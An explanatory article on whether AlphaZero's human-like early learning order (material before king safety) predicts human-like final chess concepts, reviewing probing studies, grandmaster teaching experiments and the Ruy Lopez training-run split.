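# Does a human-like learning order predict human-like final concepts in trained agents?

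## What does it mean for learning order to predict final concepts?

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, taught itself chess from the rules alone, without using human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that after about four hours of training it outperformed Stockfish, the program that had won the 2016 computer chess championship. Researchers have since studied what AlphaZero learned during training, and in what order.

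AlphaZero's learning order looks familiar at first. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that the program's estimates of who was winning tracked material (the total value of each side's pieces) early in training, and king safety (how well the king is protected from attack) only later. Piece values are also among the first things human beginners learn. The concepts AlphaZero ends up with look less familiar. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from the trained program and showed examples to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world title. The grandmasters called some of the moves "something new" and even "not natural".

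So a learner that began much as people do ended up with ideas that surprised some of the best human players. Either the early resemblance is weak evidence about the final concepts, or it is evidence for something narrower than it first appears. An early version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2021) gives a practical reason to care whether the final concepts are human-like. If the inner workings of strong networks bear no resemblance to human concepts, people will be limited in how well they can understand even a faithful explanation of a network's decisions.

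### How AlphaZero learns

At AlphaZero's centre is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes a chess position $s$ and returns two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The policy $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move, and the value $v$ is an estimate of the game's result, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

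AlphaZero chooses a move by combining the network with tree search, which explores possible continuations one line of play at a time. At each point, the search favours moves that have a high probability under the policy, have led to high values so far, and have not yet been tried often. The number of visits to each move then gives a second set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which are usually better than the network's initial probabilities because they are based on looking ahead. The network also keeps the search narrow. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish.

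Training runs on self-play, that is, on games against copies of itself. The parameters start out random, so the early games are poor. Search picks the moves for both sides, the rules settle the result $z$ (−1, 0 or +1), and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make this quantity smaller:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared gap between the value and the actual result. The second shrinks as the policy moves closer to the search's probabilities. The third keeps the parameters from growing too large. The adjusted network plays the next games, and its better predictions improve the search, which then gives the policy a better target. Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 of these adjustments. The formula doesn't reward resemblance to a person, so if a human concept appears in the network, it is probably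 there because it helped to predict results or good moves.

### How researchers detect a concept

A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one point in its training. A series of checkpoints lets researchers run the same test at every stage.

The test concerns the network's representations. When the network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which together are the layer's representation of the position. In one late layer of AlphaZero, the list has 16,384 unlabeled entries. A linear probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a concept from such a list. Alain and Bengio, who proposed the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), compared probes to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it.

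The bishop pair, an example that McGrath and colleagues use, shows the procedure. A player has the pair when they own both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop. A few lines of code can label any position 1 if the player to move has the pair and 0 if not. The researchers ran tens of thousands of labelled positions from human games through a checkpoint, half of them with the concept present and half without. They recorded the activations $\mathbf{z}$ at one layer and fitted weights $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ so that

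$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{z} + b)$$

came out close to the right label. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Imagine a toy network with only three activations, and a probe with weights 2, 0 and −1 and an offset of −0.5. For a position with activations 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2 the sum is 1.3, which $\sigma$ turns into about 0.79, so the probe's answer is "probably a bishop pair".

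An agent's learning order is the sequence in which concepts or skills first become measurable, by a probe or a similar method. A probe is scored by its accuracy on positions outside its training set, on a scale where coin-flipping earns zero. McGrath and colleagues fitted a fresh probe for every layer of every checkpoint they studied. As controls, they also probed the raw board input and the untrained network, since a probe might succeed only because the answer was easy to read from the board or because a large random network offers so many numbers to choose from. Improvement over both controls comes from training. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) summarizes the resulting plots as showing the bishop pair most clearly very late in training.

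A good probe score shows that information is present in the activations, but, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses, it does not show that the network depends on that information when it decides. McGrath and colleagues therefore also predicted AlphaZero's value from a short list of human concepts $\mathbf{c}$, using $\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{c} + b)$, and tracked each concept's weight across checkpoints. The finding that material comes before king safety rests on those weights. They are still only correlational, but they relate the concepts to the network's output, so they come closer than probe scores to showing which concepts the network uses.

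### Shared, machine-only and human-only concepts

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function a person can write down that assigns a number to a position. This is convenient for probing, but it guarantees that every concept on their list is a human one. Schut and colleagues needed a definition that also allows for non-human concepts, so they define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. In their everyday example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can then identify beaks in birds. They test a concept by teaching it to another learner and checking whether that learner then does better on new cases. In practice, they model a concept as a direction in the network's activations, and it need not have a human name.

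Schut and colleagues write H for what humans know and M for what the machine knows, which gives three regions. Shared concepts lie in both (M∩H), and material is an obvious candidate. Machine-only concepts lie in M but outside H (M−H). The standard example comes from Go, where AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, astonished commentators with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Human-only concepts lie in H but outside M (H−M), and the evidence for them is thinner. Schut and colleagues note that people play competitively and may exploit an opponent's shortage of time or energy, while AlphaZero is trained to play optimally. A sense of when a tired opponent will crack is therefore a plausible human-only concept, though one could guess without probing the network that a program trained on games against itself would have little use for it.

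The line between shared and unshared concepts is less clear than the notation suggests. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even concepts that seem shared would differ on careful inspection. They warn that researchers like to find human-like things in networks and are quick to give them human names. If a probe for king safety scores well but not perfectly, the network may hold a slightly noisy form of the human concept, or a different concept that agrees with it in most positions. These two possibilities can lead to different moves in unusual positions.

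### Two meanings of "human order"

The human learning order for chess can mean the order in which one person learns the game over some years, from lessons, books and games, or the order in which a community of players worked it out over centuries. These orders differ. For example, the Berlin defence is a way for Black to meet a very old opening called the Ruy Lopez. McGrath and colleagues recount that opening theory rated it slightly below the main alternative for many years, and that its merits became clear only relatively recently. A child who joins a chess club today may learn it in the first year.

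Teachers partly determine the order in which an individual learns chess concepts. Beginners know early on that a queen is worth more than a rook because somebody tells them. AlphaZero had no teacher, so if its order matches a beginner's, the reason may lie in the game itself, perhaps because some ideas depend on others. McGrath and colleagues, for example, find it reasonable that a grasp of what pieces are worth should come before the idea that mobile pieces are better. But beginners learn only concepts that people already know, so a matching order is little evidence about what an agent learns beyond them.

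The historical order in which people discovered ideas reaches the frontier of human knowledge. If an agent had followed that order closely and then kept going, there would be some reason to think that people would have found its later ideas in time. The evidence for comparing the two orders is limited, because historical databases mostly record the games of fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's record includes its own games as a beginner. With that caveat, McGrath and colleagues conclude from opening moves that AlphaZero "does not precisely recapitulate human history", so an agent can resemble a human beginner without resembling the history of human chess.

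### Three claims about the final concepts

"A human-like order predicts human-like concepts" could mean any of three things:

- (a) **Retention.** The agent keeps the human concepts it passed through.
- (b) **Exclusivity.** The agent has few other concepts, or none.
- (c) **Weighting.** The agent gives its concepts the relative importance that people give them, and combines them as people do.

An agent could satisfy one of these and fail the others. None of them requires the agent to have every human concept, so an agent could satisfy all three and still have no concept of a tired opponent.

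If a human-like learning order predicts human-like final concepts, agents that learn in that order should also end up with more human-like concepts than agents that don't. Suppose that every strong chess network ended up with the same human concepts, whatever order it had learned them in. Retention would then hold for AlphaZero, but knowing its learning order would not improve a forecast based on its strength alone. The best evidence would come from comparing the final concepts of agents that learned in a human-like order with those of agents that did not. A single program's history can hardly establish that learning order predicts final concepts, though it can refute a strict enough version of the claim.

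Retention is the easiest claim to check. It gains support if probes for a concept do as well at the last checkpoint as they did when the concept first appeared, and more support if damaging the concept harms play. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the second kind of test in language models, where researchers find the direction that carries a feature, remove it, and measure how much performance changes. A falling probe score counts against retention. In at least one case, McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's representations first came to match Stockfish's formula for threats more closely and then, as the program grew stronger, less closely. But a score could also fall because the network stored the concept in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or replaced it with a better notion of a threat than the one in Stockfish's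 code.

Exclusivity is harder to establish because probes cannot test it. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that an investigator has to choose a property before probing for it, so a concept that only the machine has will never be among those tested. Learning order has the same limitation. It ranks concepts that people already know how to measure, and a concept with no human counterpart has no position in the human sequence to compare with. An agent could therefore match humans perfectly on the shared concepts and still have any number of concepts that humans lack.

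Evidence on exclusivity has to come from searches that start from the network. Schut and colleagues looked for directions that separate AlphaZero's chosen plans from the ones it rejected, then filtered the resulting concepts for teachability and novelty. The teachability filter kept a concept if examples of it improved an earlier checkpoint's choice of moves in new positions. The novelty filter kept a concept if they could reconstruct it better from representations of AlphaZero's games than from those of human games. A concept that passes both filters is evidence against the strict form of exclusivity. Testing the looser form, "few others", requires counting concepts, and there is no agreed way to do that. If a search found no such concepts, that would support exclusivity only to the extent that we trust the search to find any that exist.

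Hewitt and colleagues reject the view that the gap between human and machine understanding closes by itself as models grow. They argue that a machine may well look more and more human as it approaches human level, but one that goes beyond it will be doing things that people do not yet know how to do. If they are right, a human-like learning order before that point is poor evidence for exclusivity in the final agent.

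Weighting concerns how an agent uses its concepts, which can change greatly even when the concepts themselves barely do. Maia-2 is a chess network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low rating settings and finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts averaged about 96% accuracy, and for a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across the settings. Yet the network chose the best move 14% of the time in the lowest band of ratings and 89% in the highest. When the researchers retrained only the final layer, which turns representations into moves, the lowest band rose to 83%, so the representations already contained the information needed to find most of those moves. Maia-2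 learned from human games, and its rating setting is an input rather than a stage of training, so the experiment does not show that AlphaZero has a similar gap between its concepts and its choices. It does mean that showing that an agent shares all the human concepts would not be enough to settle the weighting claim.

Better evidence would come from positions where concepts conflict, such as a sacrifice that gives up material for an attack. The claim that the agent weights concepts as people do would gain support if it resolved these conflicts as strong human players do, and if human concepts with roughly human weights predicted its value estimates well. Schut and colleagues report signs of the opposite, including that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do.

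Some findings could count against either exclusivity or weighting. Schut and colleagues use "superhuman knowledge" for both knowledge that people lack and new ways of reasoning over knowledge they have, and many of the ideas they extracted combine familiar principles in unfamiliar ways. Such a combination could be a new concept or a set of old ones with different weights. The paper's definition of a concept suggests a way to decide. If a learner who already knows the parts improves on new positions after being taught the combination, it is a concept, and this counts against exclusivity. If the learner only needed to hear that material matters less than they thought, the disagreement is about weighting.

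## How closely does AlphaZero's learning of chess follow the human order?

Most of the evidence for a human-like learning order in chess comes from one study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, which McGrath and colleagues wrote with former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. An article on the chess news site ChessBase described the program's shift of emphasis from material to king safety as "surprisingly human-like", since people also start by counting pieces. The study supports that description for the early part of training, but its results on openings are hard to reconcile with a human-like order. Its measurements also cover less of AlphaZero's knowledge than the phrase "learning order" might suggest.

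### How McGrath and colleagues dated each concept

McGrath and colleagues retrained AlphaZero from random parameters for a million steps. Each step adjusted the parameters once, using 4,096 positions from recent self-play games. Every 1,000 steps, the updated network took over generating new games. The researchers date everything by step, so "at 32,000" means after 32,000 steps, or about 3% of the way through training.

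The researchers tested for 116 concepts they programmed themselves, such as whether a player has a pawn pinned to the king, and for others taken from the formula that the chess engine Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate a position. The terms in that formula define ideas that chess players usually leave vague, like mobility (how freely the pieces can move).

Many of these concepts are quantities rather than yes-or-no properties like the bishop pair. For a quantity, the probe is a plain weighted sum of activations, and its score on new positions is

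$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $c_i$ is the true value of the concept in position $i$, $g_i$ is the probe's answer and $\bar{c}$ is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always answers with the average scores 0. Suppose three positions have mobility scores of 2, 4 and 6, and the probe answers 3, 4 and 5. Its squared errors add up to 2, the squared distances from the average add up to 8, and $r^2$ is 0.75.

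A probe that reads thousands of activations can easily fit coincidences, so McGrath and colleagues made their probes sparse. They fitted each probe by minimising the squared error plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$, on the size of the weights. This penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only the activations that help most. They then plotted each concept's scores against training time and depth, across the network's 20 main layers, in what they call "what–when–where plots".

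A rising score means that training has made a concept easier to compute from the network's activations with a weighted sum. It doesn't mean that the network has gained information about the position, because every activation is computed from the board and can't contain anything about the position that the board doesn't already determine. In this sense, a concept has emerged once a weighted sum of the activations is enough to compute it.

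Probes reveal little about when AlphaZero learns material, the simplest concept. Piece counts are sums over the board, so a linear probe can compute them from the raw input before any training. Regressing AlphaZero's value estimate on human concepts is more informative, because it shows when the network starts to predict better results for the side with extra pieces. McGrath and colleagues ran two versions of this regression. One used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The other used six broad Stockfish terms: material, space, mobility, threats, king safety and imbalance (a correction for particular combinations of pieces). They rescaled the six terms to a common spread to make the weights comparable, and averaged the results over three training runs with different random initial parameters.

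### From material to king safety

At the start of training, none of the six weights differs reliably from zero. By 2,000 steps, the weights for material and space do. Those for king safety, threats and mobility become distinguishable from zero only after 8,000 steps, and grow substantially only from about 32,000. Probe scores for many concepts also stay low until about 32,000 steps, then climb steeply. Imbalance picks up a small weight at 32,000 steps but soon drops back to roughly zero.

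AlphaZero starts learning about material first but takes a long time to finish. McGrath and colleagues place most of the learning between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, but the relative values of the pieces settle near the conventional ones only after 128,000. Chess primers usually give those values as 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. AlphaZero was therefore still learning the rook's value well after it had begun to take king safety into account, whereas a human beginner gets all these values in one lesson. AlphaZero resembles human learners in the order in which it started on these concepts, but it did not finish one before starting the next.

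AlphaZero learned openings in a burst. For the first 25,000 training steps, its policy spread probability almost evenly over the available moves. Within roughly the next 30,000 steps, it came to favour the two most popular first moves in human chess, 1. e4 and 1. d4, which advance the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares. Black's four standard replies to 1. e4 together had 20% of the probability at the start, the share four moves would get if all twenty legal moves were equally likely, and 80% by 60,000 steps. Some early preferences didn't last. After 1. e4 e5, the policy briefly favoured pushing the queen's pawn, then switched to developing a knight, the usual human choice.

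McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero could recognise good openings only once it had the concepts needed to judge the positions they lead to. Piece values therefore had to come first, followed by rapid learning of basic openings and then long refinement. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is that the timing matches. AlphaZero was improving quickly at everything during those training steps, and two skills can improve together without one depending on the other.

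Before seeing the other results, Kramnik studied 100-game matches between checkpoints from a single training run. The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in every game. Kramnik judged that the weaker version evaluated material only crudely and got it wrong in complicated exchanges, while the stronger one evaluated it soundly. The 64,000-step version then won 79 games against the 32,000-step version and lost one. He thought the main difference was king safety in unbalanced positions, because the earlier version overrated its own attacks and underrated its opponent's. The 128,000-step version won 52 games against the 64,000-step version and lost 8. It was much better at predicting which attacks would work, so it could accept a sacrifice, defend, and win with the extra material. He saw less difference between these two versions in positional play (slow manoeuvring for lasting advantages)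 and in endgames. The 2021 preprint of the study includes the general remark that tactical skill seemed to come before positional skill.

These judgements are valuable because they don't depend on Stockfish's formulas. If material had come before king safety only because of how Stockfish defines the two, a grandmaster watching the games would have no reason to see the same order. They also show a weakness that can't be seen in the weights. Material already influenced AlphaZero's value at 2,000 steps, yet at 16,000 the program still lost games because it could not count material correctly through a series of captures. But this is one expert's reading of one training run, the expert is an author of the study, and a grandmaster will naturally describe what he sees in grandmasters' terms. If the 64,000-step version had also improved in some way that chess players have no word for, he probably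 couldn't have described it much more precisely than "somewhat stronger in all aspects".

### Space, first moves and the Ruy Lopez

The early appearance of space doesn't fit the beginner's order very well. Chess teachers generally treat space as a strategic idea for players who already know how to avoid losing pieces and getting mated. Space appeared in AlphaZero's value estimates at the same time as material, before threats and king safety.

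Stockfish's "space" is a narrow formula and may not be quite the idea that teachers have in mind. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of another chess network, notes that the endgame version of Stockfish's space term is zero in every position, whereas a human player can talk about having more room in an endgame. But the same objection would weaken the matches too, since Stockfish's king safety is also a formula. The match on material is not very surprising in itself, because if the six terms had arrived in a random order, material would have been among the first two a third of the time.

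Comparing AlphaZero with the history of chess gives a clearer mismatch. McGrath and colleagues measured how varied White's first move was, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of move $i$. The result is in bits, and $2^H$ can be read as the number of equally likely moves that would give the same variety. White has 20 legal first moves, so a completely even choice has an entropy of $\log_2 20$, or 4.32 bits. That is where AlphaZero began. After a million steps its entropy averaged 2.86 bits across runs, equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves. Recorded human games went the other way. Between 1400 and 1800 nearly everyone opened with 1. e4, and the entropy was 0.33 bits, barely more than one move. By the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87 bits at the top level, or a little under four moves.

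Different starting points explain much of why the two trends run in opposite directions. An untrained network starts with nearly even probabilities, so its entropy had little room to rise. The human record starts with players who already agreed on the best first move. AlphaZero also trained on quick games with added randomness to encourage exploration, so McGrath and colleagues warn against reading much into its eventual preference for 1. d4. They leave open whether the contrast reflects a real difference between people and networks or only a difference between the two records.

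Their result on the Ruy Lopez is harder to explain away. In this opening, White's third move brings a bishop out to b5, and Black has two main replies: the Berlin defence, which develops a knight, and 3…a6, which challenges the bishop with a pawn. Many players now consider them equally good. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times and compared the policy's probabilities after a million steps:

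| Training run | Berlin defence (3…Nf6) | 3…a6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

With the same rules and training objective, two runs settled on the move that human theory preferred for many years, and two settled on the Berlin, whose merits theory recognised late. In one of the Berlin runs, the policy adopted the move rapidly after about 100,000 steps, a tenth of the way through training. McGrath and colleagues conclude that there are several paths to chess mastery, even for AlphaZero. But the two replies are about equally good, so the split shows that chance can decide between moves of similar strength, not that it can change the order in which a run learns concepts such as material and king safety.

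### What the probe scores leave open

A probe can predict a concept accurately by detecting something that is only correlated with it. McGrath and colleagues found a likely example when they examined the largest errors of their probe for Stockfish's total score. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe's estimate favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange.

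They attribute this to how the two programs search. Stockfish extends its search through a series of captures, so its formula can ignore a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to account for the coming loss of the queen. If this is right, the network represented a quantity that usually agreed with Stockfish's score but differed from it systematically. An average score over thousands of ordinary positions would hide that difference.

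The probes also reveal less about the network's later layers. Their scores typically rise through the first ten layers and then level off or fall. McGrath and colleagues infer that later layers either select moves or compute features outside their list of concepts. They also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds recurring patterns in activations without a list of concepts, but most of the patterns it found in the later layers remain unexplained. The published learning order therefore mainly describes the earlier half of the network, and nobody knows in what order the rest developed.

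After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score becomes harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers. Imbalance can be read from early layers but not from the last one, which fits its negligible weight in AlphaZero's value estimate. AlphaZero hasn't necessarily forgotten these concepts, since later layers may already have used the information. But knowing when a concept first appeared can't replace measuring it at the end of training.

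### Hex and Leela Chess Zero

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-style agent that plays Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain of stones. They combined probes with behavioural tests of whether the agent could use a concept in unfamiliar positions. They argue that good performance can hide flaws in a trained system, and their supplement shows that the agent often wasted moves.

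They also found that tree search discovered concepts before the network learned to encode them. This matters for chess because McGrath and colleagues probed the network without its search. With search, AlphaZero might have protected its king by looking ahead before probes could detect king safety in its network. A person's chess knowledge includes what they can calculate, so human beginners should be compared with the whole player, whose learning order may differ from the network's.

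The location of concepts in a Hex agent's network partly agrees with the chess results. Lovering and colleagues found that the final layers best encoded short-term endgame planning, while the middle layers encoded longer-term plans. In chess, the probe score for an immediate threat of checkmate kept rising through the whole network. Neither finding is evidence about whether people learn the concepts in the same order, and Lovering and colleagues did not set out to compare their agent with human learners.

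McGrath and colleagues did not release AlphaZero's network, so outside researchers can't simply rerun their tests, but they could repeat the analysis on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published replication across Leela's training checkpoints. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* follows 93 Stockfish concepts through the layers of one finished Leela network and finds that most preferences stay fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 10, then rise or fall smoothly. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* varies the Elo setting of Maia-3, a network trained to imitate people, while leaving its parameters fixed. Both papers describe how a trained network computes a move, and neither shows the order in which it learned to do so.

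### How strong is the premise?

There is good evidence that AlphaZero began to value material before king safety. The regression shows this on average over three runs, and Kramnik saw a similar progression in the games. The evidence for the broader claim that AlphaZero learned chess in the human order is much weaker, because McGrath and colleagues did not measure human beginners. The comparison relies instead on common knowledge about how people learn and on a historical record that doesn't match AlphaZero's progression.

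A better test would fit the same six weights to the judgements of human players at rising Elo ratings and compare the resulting sequence with AlphaZero's. It could also include ideas that AlphaZero might learn in a different order from humans. In Go, for example, a self-taught program was late to learn ladders, which human beginners learn early. Even a close match might only mean that material is the easiest useful thing to learn about chess.

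Timing also limits the premise, since almost all of the human-like sequence falls within the first 128,000 steps, about 13% of the training run. McGrath and colleagues describe the rest as refinement, in which the network learns to make sophisticated trade-offs. Those later steps also shaped the final network, and we can infer little about what AlphaZero learned during them from the progression from material to king safety.

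## Does AlphaZero end with chess concepts that humans lack?

Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in the later part of AlphaZero's training, after the period that resembles a person learning chess. Their study, released as a preprint in 2023 and published in *PNAS* in 2025, is the main evidence that AlphaZero finished training with chess knowledge that people lack. Its results are good evidence that the program uses familiar ideas in ways that surprise some of the best players alive. They are weaker evidence that it has concepts that are new in a stricter sense, partly because a grandmaster can know every relevant idea and still miss a move.

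### Finding a concept without naming it

Probes can find only concepts that someone has already named, so Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's choices instead. They paired the line of play its tree search chose with a worse line, meaning one that had a lower value or that the search had visited less often. They left out pairs the search rated about equally, since the choice between those could be arbitrary. For the remaining pairs, they assumed that some concept explained the choice, and that this concept corresponds to a direction in the activations along which the chosen line scores higher than the rejected one at every step.

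Let $\mathbf{z}_t^+$ be the activations at one layer after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $\mathbf{z}_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of the rejected one. The method looks for the vector $\mathbf{v}$ that solves

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}_t^+ \ge \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

where $T$ is the length of the lines. The quantity $\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights in $\mathbf{v}$, ignoring their signs. Keeping it small makes the vector sparse, like the probes in the earlier study, so that the concept contains nothing irrelevant.

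As printed, the problem has a trivial solution. If every weight is zero, both lines score zero, the conditions hold, and the sum is as small as it can be. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, reuse sparse concept vectors on a chess network that plays without search, and they write the condition as a strict inequality, which rules out the zero vector. Another remedy is to require the chosen line to win by a fixed margin. Take a margin of 1, a toy layer with only two activations, and lines that are two moves long:

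| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (5, 3) | (1, 1) | (4, 2) |
| After move 2 | (2, 4) | (3, 2) | (−1, 2) |

The vector (0, 0.5) gives the chosen line an advantage of exactly 1 after each move. No smaller vector works, because the largest entry in the second difference is 2, and weights that add up to less than 0.5 can't produce a gap of 1 from it. A vector that uses only the first activation, such as (0.25, 0), works after one move, where that activation is 5 in the chosen line and 1 in the rejected one, but after the second move it gives the rejected line the higher score. The "concept" in this toy case is therefore whatever the second activation responds to.

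Some plans work by preventing something, so the full method also allows the inequality to run the other way, with the concept weaker in the chosen line. It then compares the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later, which adds conditions, so fewer vectors meet them all by chance. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) uses a related method that keeps the contrast between good and bad lines but separates the features both lines share from those that differ, to remove whatever belongs to the starting position.

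Even with these refinements, the conditions are easy to satisfy. Layer 19, where much of the search took place, has 16,384 activations, and one position supplies far fewer inequalities. Many of the resulting vectors fit only the position they came from or represent ideas that players already have. A vector might even track only the network's estimate of who is winning, since that estimate tends to be higher along the chosen line. The findings therefore depend on how the researchers filtered the candidates.

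### Late, teachable and novel

The researchers first filtered the positions by running AlphaZero's games through two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, and keeping those where the two policies disagreed about the best move. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, identifies the weaker version as the checkpoint after 512,000 steps and reports 3,974 such positions. By the standard Elo formula, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one. Both versions came from long after AlphaZero began to value material and king safety, so they probably differed in something more advanced.

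To decide which layers to search, the researchers fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, did the same with positions from grandmasters' games, and compared the rank of the resulting activations. Rank counts independent directions of variation, so an activation that is always exactly twice another adds nothing to it. At layer 19, the rank was 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. At layer 23, which belongs to the policy, the ranks were 6,544 and 6,771. Layers 20 and 21 showed almost no difference, so they searched mainly layers 19 and 23.

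Schut and colleagues treat rank as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts, and read the gap, about 5% at layer 19, as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. The rank of the raw input was slightly lower for AlphaZero's games (728 against 730), so more varied boards alone don't explain the gap. But two collections of games can put the same pieces on the same squares and still combine them differently, and later layers respond to combinations. The extra directions could therefore reflect unusual positions, even if AlphaZero has no unusual ideas about how to play them. The comparison was a sensible way to choose layers, but on its own it is weak evidence for new concepts.

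The researchers next tested whether each candidate vector's concept could be taught to an earlier checkpoint that had not yet learned it. For each vector, they collected "prototypes", which are positions where the vector favours AlphaZero's chosen line over a rejected one. The student was the latest checkpoint whose preferred move matched the final network's in less than 20% of the test positions. They trained it to imitate the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

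Any student might improve by imitating a much stronger player, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students who saw a concept's prototypes improved more on new examples of that concept than students who saw random positions. The surviving vectors are therefore unlikely to represent only who is winning, because such a vector would fit almost any well-chosen plan, and its prototypes should teach students no more than random positions do.

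However, the students who trained on a concept's prototypes also did better on random positions than the students who had trained on random positions. We wouldn't expect this if students learned only one narrow idea from the prototypes. The concepts may be broadly useful, but the selected positions may also have been better training material for reasons unrelated to the vector used to select them.

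Novelty came last. The researchers extracted a set of basic directions from the activations that human games produce, and another set from AlphaZero's games. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first $k$ directions in each set and compared the errors:

$$\text{novelty}(k) = \text{error}_{\text{human}}(k) - \text{error}_{\text{AlphaZero}}(k)$$

Suppose a concept vector is (0.6, 0.8) and each set contains only one direction, (1, 0) for the human games and (0, 1) for AlphaZero's. The best reconstruction from the human games is (0.6, 0), with an error of 0.8, and the best from AlphaZero's games is (0, 0.8), with an error of 0.6. The score is the difference, 0.2, and because it is positive, the concept counts as novel for $k = 1$. The researchers kept a real concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17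 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters.

### What four grandmasters learned

According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a 2024 post by the chess blogger jk_182 on the website Lichess, the four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts, or told the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept.

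Schut and colleagues judged the answers against AlphaZero's solutions and reported these scores without saying which player was which:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The paper lists the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits a final score of 7 out of 16 (44%) better than 7 out of 15. It does not pool the four players' results, but the printed counts add up to 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before teaching and 24 of 51 (47%) after. If the fourth player's final score was out of 16, the second total would be 24 of 52.

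Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. With 8 rises and 2 falls adding up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error would be about 0.3 even if the gains were spread as evenly as possible. In that best case, the average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, so the correction weakens the result but doesn't overturn it.

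The last phase used different puzzles from the first, and these might have been easier. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, which protects against systematic bias but not against luck. If the teaching had no effect and the players were always going to solve the same 37 of the 103 puzzles, a random division would put 24 or more of those 37 in the last phase only about 2% of the time. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the overall rise, though it could easily explain the result on a single concept. If a player could already solve two of a concept's eight puzzles, there is a 21% chance that both would land in the last phase, and the score would rise from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 without any learning.

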